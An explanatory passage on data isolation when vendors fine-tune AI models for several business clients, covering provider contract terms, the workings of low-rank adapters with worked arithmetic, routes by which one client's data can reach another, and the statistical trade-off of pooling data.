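Feedback is a wider exception. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, let the company "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation". If an organisation's owner turns on feedback sharing, a member who clicks "thumbs down" in OpenAI's testing tool can send OpenAI the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

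OpenAI also offers some organisations up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models if they share their traffic, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, online in September 2026. Fifty wholesalers of A's size would send about 500,000 tokens of order lines a day, at 200 lines each and 50 tokens a line, so the vendor could process them free. But OpenAI tells customers not to share confidential or proprietary information, which rules out A's orders. It also requires customers to have the necessary permissions, so the vendor would need A's agreement.

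AWS's service terms contain a less visible exception. For several AI services outside Bedrock, including Textract, which reads scanned documents, customers "agree and instruct" that AWS may use their content to improve the service. If the content is not personal data, AWS may also use it to develop its other AI technologies and those of its affiliates. A needs non-personal data protected too, because an invoice without names still shows A's purchase prices. A vendor could therefore choose Bedrock for its no-training promise and still expose A's invoices by scanning them with Textract. The vendor can prevent this with an opt-out setting that covers its whole organisation.

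The name on the invoice can mislead a client about who handles its data. AWS sells access to "Claude Platform on AWS", but Anthropic handles the data outside AWS and under Anthropic's terms.

### The customer is the vendor

Microsoft's promise that a model is "available exclusively for your use" is made to the forecasting vendor. Wholesaler A has no contract with Microsoft. If the vendor fine-tunes one model on both A's and B's orders, the vendor has exclusive use of that model, and running it for both wholesalers is consistent with Microsoft's promises about exclusive use.

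AWS also promises not to use its customers' content to compete with their products. Like the EU's gatekeeper rule, this promise protects the vendor but not A.

A therefore needs the same promise from the vendor. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers bars OpenAI from using the customer's content to train any models, or "otherwise for commercial advantage", without explicit agreement. The only exception is fine-tuning and similar work "solely for the benefit and use of Customer". If the vendor's contract with A contained that clause and named A as the customer, the vendor could train a model on A's orders for A but nobody else.

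### How a low-rank adapter works

AWS copies the base model for each customer that fine-tunes it, and trains only that customer's copy. A vendor with many small clients can save most of the storage by using low-rank adapters instead of full copies.

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. A low-rank adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

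W′ = W + U × V

U has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and V has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so the computer can add the two. Training adjusts only U and V, which hold 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in W. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how many independent kinds of change the adapter can make. A rank of 16 is usually enough to teach a model a company's products and style, though perhaps not a new language.

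An example shows how one server can work for two clients. Suppose the base model's weights W have two rows, (1, 2) and (0, 1), and clients A and B both send the input (3, 1). The base model outputs (5, 1), because 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1. The server then adds a correction from each client's adapter. A's adapter has U = (1, −1) and V = (0.5, 0.5), and B's has U = (0, 1) and V = (1, −1). For both clients, V times the input is 2, and the server multiplies that by U to get the correction.

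| Request from | Base result | Adapter adds | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | (2, −2) | (7, −1) |
| B | (5, 1) | (0, 2) | (5, 3) |

The server keeps one copy of the base in memory and looks up the client's adapter when a request arrives. It can process requests from different clients together, since the base calculation is the same for everyone. A base with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. If the vendor attaches adapters to 64 matrices of the size above, each client's adapter takes up about 17 megabytes. The base and fifty adapters together need about 15 gigabytes, compared with 700 for fifty full copies.

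### Why B's model contains nothing from A

If A retrains its adapter, B's result in the table is still (5, 3). B's model depends on W and on B's own adapter. A can't change either one, because the provider finished W before the vendor's clients sent any orders, and the vendor trained B's adapter only on B's orders.

In differential privacy terms, giving each client a separate adapter guarantees ε = 0 for everything client A has contributed, as far as the weights that serve other clients are concerned. Unlike VaultGemma's guarantee, this one needs no noise, but it holds only if the base model stays frozen and each adapter serves only its owner.

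Separate models also make deletion simple. Microsoft's customers can delete a fine-tuned model at any time. If A leaves, the vendor can delete A's adapter, which removes what the model learned from A's orders without affecting the other forty-nine wholesalers.

A separate model for each client also removes most of the legal difficulty, because the vendor uses A's orders only for A. The vendor can remain A's processor under the GDPR, and in US antitrust law it resembles Cendyn more than RealPage.

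### The routes that remain

OpenAI runs a fine-tuned model only until it retires the base model, and the customer then needs a new one. If a provider or vendor trains the next base on its clients' data, A's orders help train the model B uses. Promises about content may also not cover everything a client reveals. AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve them, and it does not count the names and tags customers give their resources as customer content. OpenAI classes usage statistics and the list of fields a customer wants in its answers as "system data". If a vendor names one of those fields "June cola discount", a promise about content may not protect A's plan.

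A vendor can also undo the isolation by merging adapters. Averaging all its wholesalers' adapters would produce a decent general forecaster, but the wholesalers would be sharing a model again. If there were only two clients, anyone who could read the weights could work out A's adapter by subtraction. Clients of a hosted service can't normally read the weights, but B could still query the merged model.

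Evaluation can also pass information between clients, though less of it. Suppose the vendor trains eight versions of B's adapter and keeps the one that best predicts A's sales. A's data then influences B's model only through the choice among eight versions, which conveys at most three bits of information. A dashboard that compares B's results with "similar wholesalers" could reveal far more, especially if A is the only similar one.

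The software around the model has to keep clients apart. A server that attaches the wrong adapter lets B use A's whole model. Servers also cache, or store for reuse, their calculations for recently processed text. If clients share a cache, an unusually quick answer can be a sign that someone else recently sent the same text. OpenAI does not share prompt caches between organisations, but the vendor counts as one organisation, so this does not separate A's and B's requests if the vendor sends them through one account. Keeping their stored documents and past conversations apart depends on the vendor's access checks.

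If client B gets the same answer as client A, that does not prove a leak. AWS and OpenAI both warn that their models may give different customers similar output, and two assistants built on the same base model will often word a delivery notice identically.

### What an adapter remembers, and who can ask it

Even a small adapter has room for records. At two bytes a number, the adapter for one matrix is 262,144 bytes. An order line of 50 tokens is about 200 characters, so one matrix's adapter could hold about 1,300 lines. Adapters for 64 matrices could hold about 84,000, which is more than a year of A's evening orders. Training stores text much less efficiently than this, but lack of space won't prevent memorisation.

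In JetBrains's tests, membership inference worked well after ordinary fine-tuning and much less well on an adapter trained with differential privacy. Repetition increases the risk, and a café that orders weekly adds its owner's number to A's data with every order.

With an isolated model, only people with access to A's assistant can extract that number. They are mostly A's own staff, some of whom should not see every customer's prices. If A opened the assistant to cafés, one café could try to get another's discount out of it. A stolen login would expose the same data. So A still has to remove phone numbers and margins from the training data, or limit the assistant to people allowed to see them.

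Another option is to use a customer's data without training a model on it. Azure has a feature that finds relevant passages in a customer's own files and adds them to the prompt. The files stay where the customer put them, and the model stores nothing from the exchange. This suits price lists and delivery times, which change often and which only some staff are allowed to see. It is less suitable for forecasting, where the model has to learn patterns from thousands of orders.

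### What isolation costs

Clients with separate models don't benefit from each other's data. The loss may be small for large companies, since MELLODDY's shared model was only slightly better than the drug companies' own models.

Small clients lose more when each client has a separate model. Suppose the vendor wants to estimate the ratio of a new drink's second-month sales to its first-month sales, and this ratio varies between launches with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The typical error in the estimated average is 30 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of launches. This assumes, for simplicity, that the launches are independent and the wholesalers' customers are alike.

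| | Launches seen | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 3.0 points |
| B alone | 4 | 15.0 points |
| A and B pooled | 104 | 2.9 points |

Pooling cuts B's error by four fifths but barely helps A, so B would gladly give up isolation and A has little reason to. A vendor trying to win many small clients would also prefer pooling. New clients with no history stand to gain the most from it, and they are the clients the vendor most needs to impress.

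Vendors have other reasons to go back to pooling client data. One shared model is easier to maintain and test than fifty separate ones, and its improvements help sell subscriptions. Atlassian began pooling its clients' metadata in August 2026. OpenAI gives free tokens to customers who share their data, which shows that the data is worth paying for. AWS may use content from the free version of Amazon Q Developer, its programming assistant, to improve that product unless the user opts out.

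Keeping a separate fine-tuned model for each client also depends on the provider continuing to offer fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told developers that organisations which had not used its self-service fine-tuning before could no longer start. A vendor in that position has to rely on prompts and document search, or fine-tune a model from another provider.

### Sharing part of the model

A vendor can also share one part of a model and isolate the rest, as MELLODDY's companies did with their private heads. With adapters, each client's matrix would have three parts:

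W′ = W + (shared U × V) + (client's own U × V)

The vendor trains the shared adapter on data that the clients have agreed to pool, and each private adapter only on its owner's data. For the wholesalers, the vendor could train the shared adapter on orders at least a year old, with customers' names and prices removed. It would use A's current prices, June promotion and notes on particular cafés to train only A's own adapter.

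Anything in the shared adapter can still leak, so the choice of data matters more than the design. In the seaside town where A is the only wholesaler, even old orders without names describe A. The vendor would also need every contributor's permission for the shared adapter and would have to retrain it when one withdrew, although that is far less work than retraining the base. A client that refuses can still use the base with its own adapter. If the vendor gives the shared adapter to clients that refuse, A has no reason to contribute, but if it doesn't, B, with its four launches, can hardly refuse.
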